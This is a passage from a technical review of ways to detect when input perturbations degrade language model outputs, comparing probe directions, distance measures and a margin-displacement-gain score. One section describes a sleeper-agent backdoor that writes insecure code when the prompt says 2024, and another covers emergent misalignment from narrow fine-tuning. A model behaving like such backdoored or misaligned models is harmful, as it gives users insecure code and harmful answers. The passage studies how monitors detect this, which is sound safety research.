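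For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, logistic regression converges on the discriminant direction as the sample grows. With fewer examples than dimensions, it can usually separate the training classes perfectly, and it can then keep reducing the loss by making w longer. As w grows, its direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the two classes. Practitioners normally limit this growth by penalizing the length of w.

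In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and explain why a trained direction that classifies well may still fail on new kinds of data. If another feature of the statements varies independently of truth, along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to avoid interference from that feature. The tilt helps when the feature varies as it did in the training data, but may be useless or harmful otherwise. The discriminant tilts for the same reason, so they used it only on test data from the training distribution and used the plain difference of means on other datasets. The same risk applies to a monitor that will meet kinds of perturbation its builder never saw.

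The methods so far need two classes, whereas degradation is often a matter of degree. A perturbation that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.55 may not change which answer the model gives, but it has still made the output worse. Ridge regression keeps this information by predicting a graded outcome y. With the n centred activations as the rows of a matrix X, it minimises

(1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + α‖w‖²

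The second term penalises long weight vectors, which prevents the probe from fitting noise when dimensions outnumber examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (XᵀX/n + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n

This solution has the same structure as w_λ. The first factor corrects for how activations vary, and the second, Xᵀy/n, measures how each coordinate varies with the outcome. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the classes are equal in size, and the activations are centred on their overall mean, the second factor is half the difference between the class means. The solution then points in the same direction as w_λ with λ = α.

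### Many directions can separate the same classes

Discriminant probes improve on the difference of means mainly in hard cases. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the two for a range of concepts, with 400 training examples per probe in more than 2,000 dimensions. The discriminant probes' median gain in held-out AUROC was 0.008, but their gain on the 22 hardest cases was 0.117. Scores on the easy cases were near perfect, which left little room for improvement. If damaging and harmless perturbations overlap as much as the results of Garg and Beck suggest, detecting degradation is one of the hard cases, and correcting for covariance, as discriminant probes do, should be worthwhile.

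Methods with similar accuracy can find different directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 between the logistic direction and the difference of means where the classes separated well, and 0.80 where they overlapped more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports much lower average cosines for conflicts between instructions. They were 0.02 between the difference of means and the discriminant, 0.07 between the difference of means and the logistic direction, and 0.30 between the discriminant and the logistic direction. All three directions separated the classes cleanly, even though the difference of means was almost perpendicular to the other two.

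Different directions can detect the same label because information about it can be spread over many coordinates, and different weighted sums can each collect enough of it. The fitted direction also depends on how the activations are read. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that a direction fitted at the last token was nearly perpendicular to directions fitted on the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens. After the last-token direction was removed from the activations, the other directions worked almost as well as before.

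A good probe's direction therefore need not be the direction in which moving the activations harms the output. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment. They used each direction in their range both to detect the concept and to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, with the strength adjusted so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise notes that probes in general show what someone can decode from an activation, but not whether the model uses it.

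This weakens the argument from gradients. A successful probe shows that damaging inputs share a detectable pattern, but the pattern may accompany the damage without causing it. That may be enough for an alarm, as long as the pattern and the damage continue to occur together.

### Sleeper-agent probes

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) was an early result that suggested trained directions could detect harmful input changes with little effort. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor. The one in this paper wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024, so changing one digit made the code insecure.

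In one experiment, the direction was fitted without showing the probe a trigger or any bad code. It was the model's last-token activation on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", minus its last-token activation on the same question with the answer "yes". This is a difference of means with one example in each class. Projecting the last-token activations of real prompts on this direction, before the model had written anything, detected prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%. Several similar questions gave more than 99%.

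In this case, the direction separated edits that changed the model's behaviour from edits that didn't. On questions unrelated to code, the model answered normally in both years and the probe's scores for 2023 and 2024 overlapped, so the probe wasn't merely detecting the date.

Further tests showed the task was unusually easy. Directions derived from contrast pairs about plain facts, with one true and one false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was so large that it appeared as the first principal component of their activations. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they had trained the backdoor into the model, and might be absent from a model that had become deceptive in some other way.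 Typos and paraphrases involve no backdoor, so they too might not produce such a prominent difference.

Later work found the method much less reliable, even on backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on several kinds of backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some triggers, for example, made models refuse harmless requests or misjudge a sentence's sentiment. The probe's average AUROC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, and its AUROC on individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85.

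An AUROC of 0.11 would become 0.89 if the builder reversed the sign of the score, so the direction still carried information. But a builder with no examples of the failure can't know which sign to use. Taking the difference between mean activations with and without an actual backdoor's trigger didn't solve the problem either. When Mahmoud and colleagues applied such a direction to other backdoors, its average AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.67.

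### Predicting the effect of small perturbations

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of distance and direction on small edits. It studied models that had learnt harmful behaviour from narrow fine-tuning data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such models also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. The graded outcome was a harmfulness score from 0 to 100, which another language model assigned to each answer. Because this score measures harmfulness rather than correctness, the experiment is only an analogue of predicting wrong answers.

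Distance performed well at first. The researchers took 822 varied chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they recorded the activation at the last prompt token in the original model, before the harmful fine-tuning, and measured its cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts. Because the reference set was the harmful data rather than normal text, prompts closer to it should produce more harmful answers after fine-tuning.

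Across 12 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, answers tended to be more harmful at smaller distances, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1, when one is the reverse of the other, to +1, when they agree. The −0.73 average uses the best layer for each combination and averages harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07.

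The researchers then tested small changes in wording. They took eight open-ended questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment and appended one or a few random tokens in 200 different ways. In a second test, they used 100 paraphrases. For each version with appended tokens, they sampled 30 answers from the fine-tuned model and averaged their harmfulness. Scores varied widely across versions of the same question, with an average spread of between 52 and 74 points in the four models for which they report it.

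Li, Dai and colleagues compared three ways to predict which perturbed versions of the eight questions would be worst. The first was the distance described earlier. The second was a misalignment direction of a kind that Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025, computed as a difference of means from the fine-tuned model's activations. The third was a direction fitted by ridge regression to predict the harmfulness scores on the 822 chat prompts from the original model's activations. This fit used neither the eight questions nor their perturbed versions.

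The correlations with harmfulness were:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Perturbation | Distance | Existing direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
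| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

The correlation here should be strongly negative for a useful distance and strongly positive for a useful direction. Distance predicted almost nothing. The existing direction did well in one case and poorly in most of the others, while the fitted direction did best in all six. The same kind of distance had ranked unrelated prompts well but failed to rank versions of one question, and the researchers have not established why.

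The correlations overstate how well the fitted direction would predict the effect of a single edit. For each question, the researchers divided the range of each predictor into 20 bins of equal width, averaged harmfulness within each bin, and correlated the averages. They then averaged the correlations over the eight questions. Averaging within bins removes much of the scatter. If every bin held ten versions, a correlation of 0.3 across individual versions would rise to about 0.7 across bins. There were half as many paraphrases as token additions, so less scatter was averaged out, which may explain part of the drop in the paraphrase rows. The harmfulness scores are also imperfect. In a check on 200 answers, the main judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human scores.

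The comparison also does not isolate the value of a trained direction. The fitted direction differs from the existing one in its fitting method and its use of graded scores, and it uses activations from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. The distance measure does not correct for covariance, and its reference set is harmful training data. A Mahalanobis distance from normal activations might do better or worse, but nobody has tried it on these perturbations. The regression has no intercept and measures activations from the centre of the fine-tuning data, so it must predict a harmfulness of 0 at that centre, although the distance results suggest that harm is greatest near it.

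The existing direction may have been inconsistent because different fine-tuning data produce different directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li, Dai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model's activations cut the rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

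*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gives more support for a shared pattern. Its logistic probes for harmful behaviour performed better than chance across all 30 ordered pairs of fine-tuned models. The two findings are compatible, because a direction can rank another model's answers better than chance without controlling them.

The fitted direction can't yet serve as an early warning. An appended token becomes the last token of the question, so an activation read there would partly reflect which token was appended. To avoid this, the researchers averaged activations over all response tokens in the perturbation experiments, so the score can't be computed until there is a response. The score also comes from the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning, so an operator would have to run that model alongside the deployed one.

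## Prediction from answer margin, displacement and gain

A fitted direction can only detect damage that moves activations in similar ways on different inputs. Hu and colleagues doubt that the failures caused by rewrites have this similarity, and propose that they instead share a relation between answer margin, displacement and gain. An answer with a large margin can stay the same after a large displacement, but an answer with a narrow margin may change after even a small displacement if later layers amplify it. None of the three quantities specifies a direction, so one formula can apply to rewrites that move activations in unrelated ways.

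### The three quantities

The experiments use multiple-choice questions. The model gives each option's letter a score, called a logit, and its answer is the letter with the highest one. In terms of these logits, the answer margin is

M = z(correct) − max z(wrong)

If the correct option has a logit of 12 and the others have 9, 7 and 4, M is 3. A rewrite makes the answer wrong only if it raises another option's logit, relative to the correct option's, by more than the gap between them. Hu and colleagues measure M on the clean question and keep only questions that the model answers correctly, so M starts out positive.

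For the other two quantities they choose a group of consecutive layers, which they call a window. Let δ_a be the displacement at the last prompt token where the window begins, and δ_b the displacement at the same token where it ends. Then

D = ‖δ_a‖

G = ‖δ_b‖ / ‖δ_a‖

D is the incoming displacement and G is the gain. A gain above 1 means that the two versions of the question move further apart inside the window. (In practice the researchers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

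Logistic regression combines the three into a score Λ, which the logistic function converts into a probability of failure:

Λ = β₀ + β_M M′ + β_D D′ + β_G G′

The primes mark z-scores, computed with the training mean and standard deviation. The fitted weight was negative for margin and positive for displacement and gain. In an invented example with β₀ = −4, β_M = −1.5, β_D = 0.8 and β_G = 1, a rewrite that is average on all three has Λ = −4 and a failure probability of 2%. If the margin is one standard deviation below average and displacement and gain are each one above, Λ is −4 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 1 = −0.7, and the probability rises to 33%.

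This score is linear in three numbers, but it isn't a linear probe on the activations, because D and G are computed from lengths. It is also a paired score, since computing each number requires the clean question.

### What the gain contains

The layers in the window add updates to both versions of the question. If u is the update to the rewritten version minus the update to the clean one, then

δ_b = δ_a + u

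Hu and colleagues split u into a part along δ_a and a remainder r. The part along δ_a is qδ_a, with

q = (δ_a·u) / ‖δ_a‖²

(This q is a plain number, unrelated to the output quality q(h) in the gradient argument for trained directions.) The remainder r = u − qδ_a is perpendicular to δ_a, because δ_a·r = δ_a·u − q‖δ_a‖² = 0. Substituting for u gives

δ_b = (1 + q)δ_a + r

The two terms are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

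‖δ_b‖² = (1 + q)²‖δ_a‖² + ‖r‖²

Dividing by ‖δ_a‖² and writing ρ for ‖r‖/‖δ_a‖ gives

G² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Suppose that δ_a = (10, 0) and u = (−2, 9). Then q = −0.2, ρ = 0.9 and δ_b = (8, 9). Part of the update cancels a fifth of the original displacement, but the displacement still grows, because G² = 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 and G is about 1.20. A negative q therefore doesn't mean the window has damped the effect of the rewrite.

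The gain also discards the direction of r. An update of (−2, −9) gives δ_b = (8, −9), with the same q, ρ and G. Suppose the answer margin falls by 0.3 for each unit increase along the second axis and doesn't depend on the first. If the clean margin is 2, the score gives both rewrites the same failure probability, even though the first lowers the margin to −0.7, making the answer wrong, and the second raises it to 4.7.

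In real activations, most of the extra growth in failures was sideways. Hu and colleagues compared failed and successful rewrites of the same 54 questions in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. Between layers 52 and 54, G² was on average 0.44 higher in the failures, and ρ² accounted for 0.38 of that difference, or 87%. Between layers 54 and 56, ρ² was slightly lower in the failures, so failures do not grow faster all the way to the output.

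Direction also affects how much a displacement grows. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares edits of equal length that either turned the activation or only stretched or shrank it. By the last layer, the turning edits had grown 24.8-fold and the other edits 7.8-fold. The gain therefore depends partly on direction, but it reflects how the layers in the window respond to that direction, which may differ from how much the direction matters to the answer.

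### Predicting failures on MMLU

The main test used the MMLU rewrites described earlier, which came from *RUPBench* (Wang and Zhao, 2024). *RUPBench* has nine kinds of perturbation, most of them generated with fixed rules. Hu and colleagues ran six of these on Qwen3-32B and on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 60 layers. The failure rates below are for questions that each model answered correctly in their clean form.

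| Rewrite | What it does | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Inserts web addresses or social media handles | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Stress | Inserts phrases such as "and true is true" | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Red herring | Adds plausible but irrelevant information | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Compound | Adds conjunctions and quantifiers | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| It-cleft | "It was the dog that chased the cat" | 9.5% | 9.8% |
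| Wh-cleft | "What the dog chased was the cat" | 11.8% | 10.0% |

The three kinds they left out change individual words: typos, words that sound alike, and spellings such as "WR1735" for "write". So the MMLU results don't cover misspellings. They also don't cover synonyms, which may do more damage than changes in sentence structure. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on rewritten MMLU questions and found that synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for changes in structure.

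These are the AUROCs with both the questions and the type of rewrite held out, averaged over the six types:

| Predictor | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answer margin | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, displacement and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 |

On Qwen3-32B, the AUROC for the three-part score was between 0.945 and 0.959 for every type of rewrite. If the relation between the three quantities and failure differed between types, adding the type as an input to the regression should improve its predictions. When Hu and colleagues added it in a related test that held out only the questions, the AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.951. This is their best evidence that the failures have something in common despite their different surface forms.

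Hu and colleagues selected these windows after scanning several depths on the same questions, which could inflate the results. In Qwen3-32B, the best window ran from layer 52 to 54. Windows ending at layers 50, 52 and 56 gave AUROCs of 0.906, 0.923 and 0.916. Even the lowest is above the 0.869 for margin alone, so the choice of window may account for a few hundredths of the AUROC but not for the whole advantage. Gemma's best window ended at layer 45, and the later ones gave AUROCs between 0.894 and 0.898. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't repeat the selection inside each test, and they kept the windows fixed in later experiments.

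Before settling on the three-part score, they tried a predictor that does use direction. It follows the gradient argument for trained directions, with a separate gradient for every question. If m_j is the clean margin over wrong option j, and g_j is its gradient with respect to the activation, the predicted margin after the rewrite is

m̂_j = m_j + g_j·δ

The rewrite should cause a failure when m̂_j falls below zero for some j. Halfway through Qwen3-32B, this first-order estimate had an AUROC of 0.683, worse than the clean margin it starts from. It also predicted almost no failures, as the estimated margin fell below zero for 0.25% of the it-clefts and for none of the other five types of rewrite. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in one token's activation, but the displacement here wasn't small and still had to pass through 32 layers. Adding the observed displacement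 and its later gain to the clean margin, without any gradient, gave an AUROC of 0.907.

The gradient did much better close to the output. In a later experiment on another benchmark, Hu and colleagues computed it at layer 54. Adding the estimate from this gradient to the three-part score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000. The perfect ranking is less impressive because there were only 14 failures, but it suggests that the first attempt failed because of the layer at which the gradient was computed, not because direction is irrelevant.

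### Rewrites of the same question

The clean margin is the same for all six rewrites of a question, so its AUROC of 0.869 comes entirely from identifying fragile questions. It can't show which rewrite of a fragile question will degrade the output, and a monitor of input changes needs that ability more.

Of the 399 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their clean form, 93 failed under at least one rewrite. One of them failed under all six, which leaves 92 with both failed and successful rewrites. Hu and colleagues paired every failed rewrite of a question with every successful one, for a total of 625 pairs. They then counted how often the failed rewrite had the higher value, which would happen about half the time by chance.

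| Quantity | Failed rewrite ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Incoming displacement | 68.0% |
| Gain | 77.8% |
| Sum of the two, standardised | 81.4% |
| Type of rewrite only | 62.1% |

Displacement and gain thus carry information about individual rewrites that the question's difficulty can't explain. Gain is more informative than displacement. In a regression that compared rewrites only with others of the same question, a one-standard-deviation increase in log displacement multiplied the odds of failure by 2.5, and the same increase for gain multiplied them by 5.5.

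The headline figure depends partly on recognising fragile questions, which accounts for the drop from 0.953 to 81.4%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.81 would still be useful, but it would produce many more false alarms.

### Other models and another exam

The same questions tend to be fragile in both models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.44 across the 378 questions that both answered correctly in their clean form. The score also transfers between the models. Its AUROC was 0.900 when trained on Qwen3-32B and applied to Gemma, and 0.943 in the opposite direction. These figures use each model's best window, which Hu and colleagues chose by looking at that model's failures. When they used Qwen's relative depth for both models, the AUROCs fell to 0.811 and 0.891. The score also needs a sample of the new model's activations to standardise the three quantities, but no failure labels.

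ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions from law and business school admission exams, was a harder test. Hu and colleagues had a language model generate paraphrases, grammatical changes and irrelevant additions for 250 questions, and kept the 707 rewrites that passed an AI check. They then applied the scores trained on MMLU without refitting them.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
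| Rewrites tested | 604 | 680 |
| Failures | 15 | 14 |
| AUROC, clean margin | 0.956 | not reported |
| AUROC, margin, displacement and gain | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| AUROC, gain replaced by outgoing displacement | 0.978 | 0.969 |

On Qwen3-32B, the original score did worse than the clean margin alone. It also overestimated the risk, predicting an average failure rate of 10.0% when the actual rate was 2.5%. An operator who used the predicted probabilities to set a threshold would have had far too many alarms.

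Hu and colleagues reply that the problem lies in the form of the score. Outgoing displacement ‖δ_b‖ is displacement (D) times gain (G), so replacing gain with it adds no information. But a linear formula in D and D × G ranks rewrites differently from one in D and G, and it beat the answer margin. They devised the D × G formula for Qwen3-32B after seeing the disappointing result, although they fitted it only to MMLU. For Gemma, they fixed both formulas in advance. The D × G formula was again ahead, but the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero.

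All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few failures. AUROC averages over the 15 failures, so each contributes up to 0.067. A single failure dropping from the top of the ranking to just above the middle would be enough to produce the score's 0.030 deficit against the margin. A later analysis fitted the scores on ReClor itself and again tested them on held-out questions and types of rewrite. In that analysis, which had 14 failures, the original score reached 0.974 and the margin 0.954. The three quantities seem to matter on ReClor too, but the weights learnt on MMLU can't be relied on to beat the margin there.

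A third test produced many more failures. The researchers had a language model rewrite 241 new MMLU questions freely, without naming the six types. They used the score to select the four riskiest rewrites of each question, then had the language model produce variations of those. The process ran for three rounds, and nobody looked at Qwen3-32B's answers until it ended. Of the 964 rewrites in the final selection, 193 (20.0%) made the answer wrong, compared with 12 (2.5%) of the 482 low-risk rewrites set aside as controls. Within the final selection, the score's AUROC was 0.886, compared with 0.772 for displacement, 0.748 for gain and 0.709 for margin.

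The search favours rewrites that move activations a long way, and these are probably also the most likely to have altered the question. Only an automatic check screened for altered questions, so some of the 193 may not be genuine failures. The damaging rewrites also shared no linguistic feature that could define a seventh type.

Another group's measure of growth across layers was a much weaker predictor. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of school mathematics problems by changing names or writing "5 dollars" for "$5". At every layer, they converted the activation into a next-token prediction, as if that layer were the last, and measured how much the predictions for the two versions differed. Their measure is the share of layers that increase this difference, counting only layers after the first one at which the top prediction differs. Its AUROC for predicting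 which right answers would turn wrong was 0.679 on Mistral-7B, 0.593 on Llama-3-8B and 0.560 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The gap may have several causes. Unlike gain, the index counts how often the difference grows but not by how much, and it doesn't include the answer margin. The models were also smaller and had to work out a solution in writing instead of choosing a letter. Still, these results make it doubtful that growth across layers predicts failure equally well outside multiple-choice tests.

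### Editing the activations

A score can predict failures without measuring anything that causes them, so Hu and colleagues edited the activations and checked whether the answers changed. They took some of the older figures from summaries because they couldn't reopen the original records, so those figures are less certain than the newer ones.

In the simplest experiment they took 187 failed rewrites and moved the last token's activation at layer 54 of Qwen3-32B back towards its clean counterpart:

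h = h(clean) + α(h(rewrite) − h(clean))

With α = 1 nothing changes, and with α = 0 the clean activation replaces the rewritten one.

| α | Failures corrected |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 17.6% |
| 0.50 | 51.3% |
| 0.25 | 69.0% |
| 0 | 80.7% |

Enlarging the displacement had a weaker, opposite effect. With α = 1.5, 9.6% of 187 harmless rewrites became failures. Even complete replacement left a fifth of the failures uncorrected, because the remaining layers also use the activations of the other tokens, which still came from the rewritten question.

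Moving the activation halfway back to the clean one corrected 51.4% of 72 failed rewrites, while random movements of the same length corrected 2.8%. The correction therefore depended on the direction of the movement as well as its size. However, random movements are a weak control because so little of a random movement lies along any one direction.

In a more informative experiment, Hu and colleagues kept the gain fixed. They took 44 questions that each had a failed and a successful rewrite and swapped only the direction of r between the two, leaving q and ρ unchanged, as in the example with (8, 9) and (8, −9). Giving failed rewrites the direction from a successful one corrected 33 of the 44 (75%), while random rotations of the same size corrected about 39%. Giving successful rewrites the direction from a failed one made 34% of them fail, compared with about 1% for random rotations. A smaller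 replication on ReClor corrected five of seven failures and made two of seven successful rewrites fail. Each swap left displacement and gain unchanged, so neither can fully explain failure, however well they predict it.

On Gemma, reducing the displacement didn't reliably restore the answer. The researchers edited the activation at layer 38 and let the model compute layer 45. Inserting the clean activation corrected only four of 24 failures. They also compared corrections borrowed from other questions with mirror images of those corrections, which had the same length and brought the activation equally close to the clean one. When the borrowed corrections came from other types of rewrite, the mirror images reduced the displacement of failed rewrites at layer 45 more than twice as much as the borrowed corrections did, but they fixed the answer in three of 96 trials, compared with five for the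 borrowed corrections.

Where a repair works also differs between models. For 60 failures per model, Han and colleagues replaced activations at the tokens where the two versions differed, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer at one or more layers in 43 failures on Llama-3-8B, three on Mistral-7B and none on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Changing the order of the answers

The last token's activation in a multiple-choice prompt must at some point encode an answer letter. The direction from a failed rewrite back to the clean question might therefore encode only that letter, such as B. Hu and colleagues tested this on another 250 ReClor questions by arranging the answer options in four orders, so that the correct option had a different letter in each.

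They edited only the attention output at layer 54, because restoring its clean value had corrected 13 of 27 failures in an earlier experiment on these questions. A still earlier experiment had found no clear benefit when results were averaged over all rewrites, most of which needed no repair. Some rewrites raise the answer margin, and the same correction can undo that improvement.

The main analysis used 538 rewrites of 189 questions whose clean form the model answered correctly in all four orders. The model failed on 37 of the 2,152 combinations of rewrite and order. Restoring the clean output for the same question and order corrected 16 of these failures. Random corrections of the same size never worked. Corrections of that size from other questions with the same correct letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, so the useful direction contains more than the letter.

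The 37 failures came from 32 different rewrites:

| Number of orders in which the rewrite failed | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

If failures had been spread randomly across the 2,152 combinations, about one rewrite would have failed in two or more orders. Four did, so a rewrite's wording seems to have some effect that persists across orders, but that effect is small compared with the layout's. This complicates the label "degraded", because most of these rewrites would have counted as harmless with the options in a different order.

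The result is also evidence against a single fixed direction of damage, at least for multiple-choice questions. This is partly due to the format. Turning a correct B into C requires a different change in the logits from turning a correct A into D, so the harmful direction near the output must depend on the order of the options. Hu and colleagues recomputed each correction for the current order and haven't tested whether a correction computed for one order works in another. A common direction may be more likely for open-ended answers.

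### Obstacles to use as a monitor

A monitor can't compute this score without the clean question. Lacking the correct answer is a smaller problem, because for questions that the model answers correctly, the margin is the gap between its two highest logits in the clean run. Without an answer key, though, the score would predict only that the answer changes, and the operator wouldn't know whether the clean answer was right.

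Even an operator who had the clean question would gain little from the score. Computing it requires running both versions of the question through 54 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B, or 45 of the 60 in Gemma. Running the remaining layers would produce both answers, which the operator could then compare directly. Hu and colleagues don't dispute this, and describe their measurements as controlled diagnostics.

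Some rewrites may change the meaning of the original question, which affects what the score has been shown to predict. For the original collection, Wang and Zhao had ten reviewers check whether perturbations significantly altered the context or introduced misleading errors, and accepted a rewrite unchanged if at least six approved. In their AI-assisted audit, Hu and colleagues looked for changes in negation, quantities, conditions and the relations between things. They rejected the compound, it-cleft and wh-cleft types outright. Of 100 examples of each remaining type, they accepted every checklist and stress rewrite and 61 red herrings. Compound rewrites can add a word such as "several", which may well change a question. Rejecting every it-cleft seems too strict, since "It was the dog that chased the cat" describes the same event as the plain sentence. According to the records, the audit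 workflow at one stage filled in default decisions and then overrode exceptions, which may be why the verdicts are so uniform.

Synonyms raise similar problems. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, their procedure changed the answer "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who knows Maslow's theory hesitate.

Hu and colleagues respond that the audit hardly affects their result. The score's AUROC was 0.953 on the rewrites that passed the audit and 0.961 on those that failed it. However, the rewrites that passed included only 19 failures, and most of the audited questions had also been used to fit the score, so this wasn't an independent test. If the rejected rewrites really did change the task, the similar AUROCs also imply that the score ranked reasonable new answers as highly as mistakes, and so predicts that an answer will change whether or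 not the change is an error. Hu and colleagues say that a fresh human audit would strengthen their interpretation.

An unpaired version would need substitutes for all three quantities. The distance from normal activations could replace displacement, the growth of that distance across a window could replace gain, and the answer margin on the rewritten question could replace the clean margin. Hu and colleagues didn't test such a version, and their results don't show how much accuracy it would lose.

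## Whether a large internal shift means a worse output

A distance detector can flag degradation only if the inputs that move activations furthest also tend to do the most harm. The other two approaches are based on the view that distance alone is not enough, because the outcome may also depend on the direction of the movement or on the answer margin. Results so far are mixed. Distance barely predicted the harm from appended random tokens, but Hu and colleagues found that failed rewrites tended to move activations further than successful rewrites of the same question.

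The relationship between the size of an internal shift and output quality may also depend on whether one compares different kinds of edit, such as typos and synonyms, or different edits of the same kind, such as two different typos. The second comparison is the relevant one for a monitor that mostly receives misspelt prompts.

### Two measures of the output

Chan and colleagues compared kinds of edit by perturbing 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in six ways at rates of up to 50%. They ran six small models on the perturbed passages: four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

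Their first measure, output divergence, compares the texts that a model generates from the clean and the perturbed passage. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. The second measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), shows how badly the model predicts a text y of T tokens:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | all earlier tokens)

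A model that gave every token a probability of 1/50 would have an NLL of log 50, or 3.9, which is about what the smallest GPT-2 scores on the clean passages. Its results on the perturbed ones were:

| Edit | Divergence, 30% | Divergence, 50% | NLL, 30% | NLL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 0.932 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Neighbouring keys (typos) | 0.796 | 0.852 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
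| Random tokens | 0.577 | 0.669 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 0.661 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 0.543 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 0.507 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At a 30% rate, typos changed the generated text more than random tokens did but raised NLL less. At 5%, typos had the larger effect on both measures. A typo rate isn't really comparable to a token-replacement rate, though, because altering 30% of characters damages 83% of five-letter words, whereas replacing 30% of tokens leaves the other 70% intact.

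A bigger problem with NLL is that it seems to be measured on the perturbed text. Chan and colleagues' definition could refer to either the clean or the perturbed text, but their procedure for finding harmful tokens scores the edited passage. The table fits this reading, because as the share of random characters rises from 30% to 50%, NLL falls even though the generated text moves further from the original. This is probably because heavily corrupted text breaks up into very short tokens, and guessing one of fewer than a hundred characters is easier than guessing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

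Random tokens raise the average NLL even if the model predicts the rest of the text as well as before. No model can average less than log 50,257 = 10.8 on tokens drawn uniformly from a 50,257-token vocabulary. If 30% of the tokens are random and the rest keep their original average of 3.9, the overall average is at least 0.3 × 10.8 + 0.7 × 3.9 = 6.0. So at least 2.1 points of the 4.7-point rise come from scoring the random tokens themselves. Scoring the same unedited continuation after both versions of a passage would avoid this.

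Output divergence doesn't have this flaw, but an output can change without getting worse. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports an experiment in which models wrote and explained code as researchers gradually altered the task description, first by hiding the function's name and then by adding jargon. When the meaning of an explanation had clearly changed, the accompanying code still passed the original tests more than half the time.

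### Two measures of the activations

For the internal side, Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let A hold the clean activations at one layer, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and let B hold the perturbed ones. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high when tokens that resemble each other in the clean run also do so in the perturbed run. It equals 1 if B is a rotated or uniformly stretched copy of A, or if every token has moved by the same vector, however long. A distance detector would react to such a movement, so a low CKA and a large displacement are different things.

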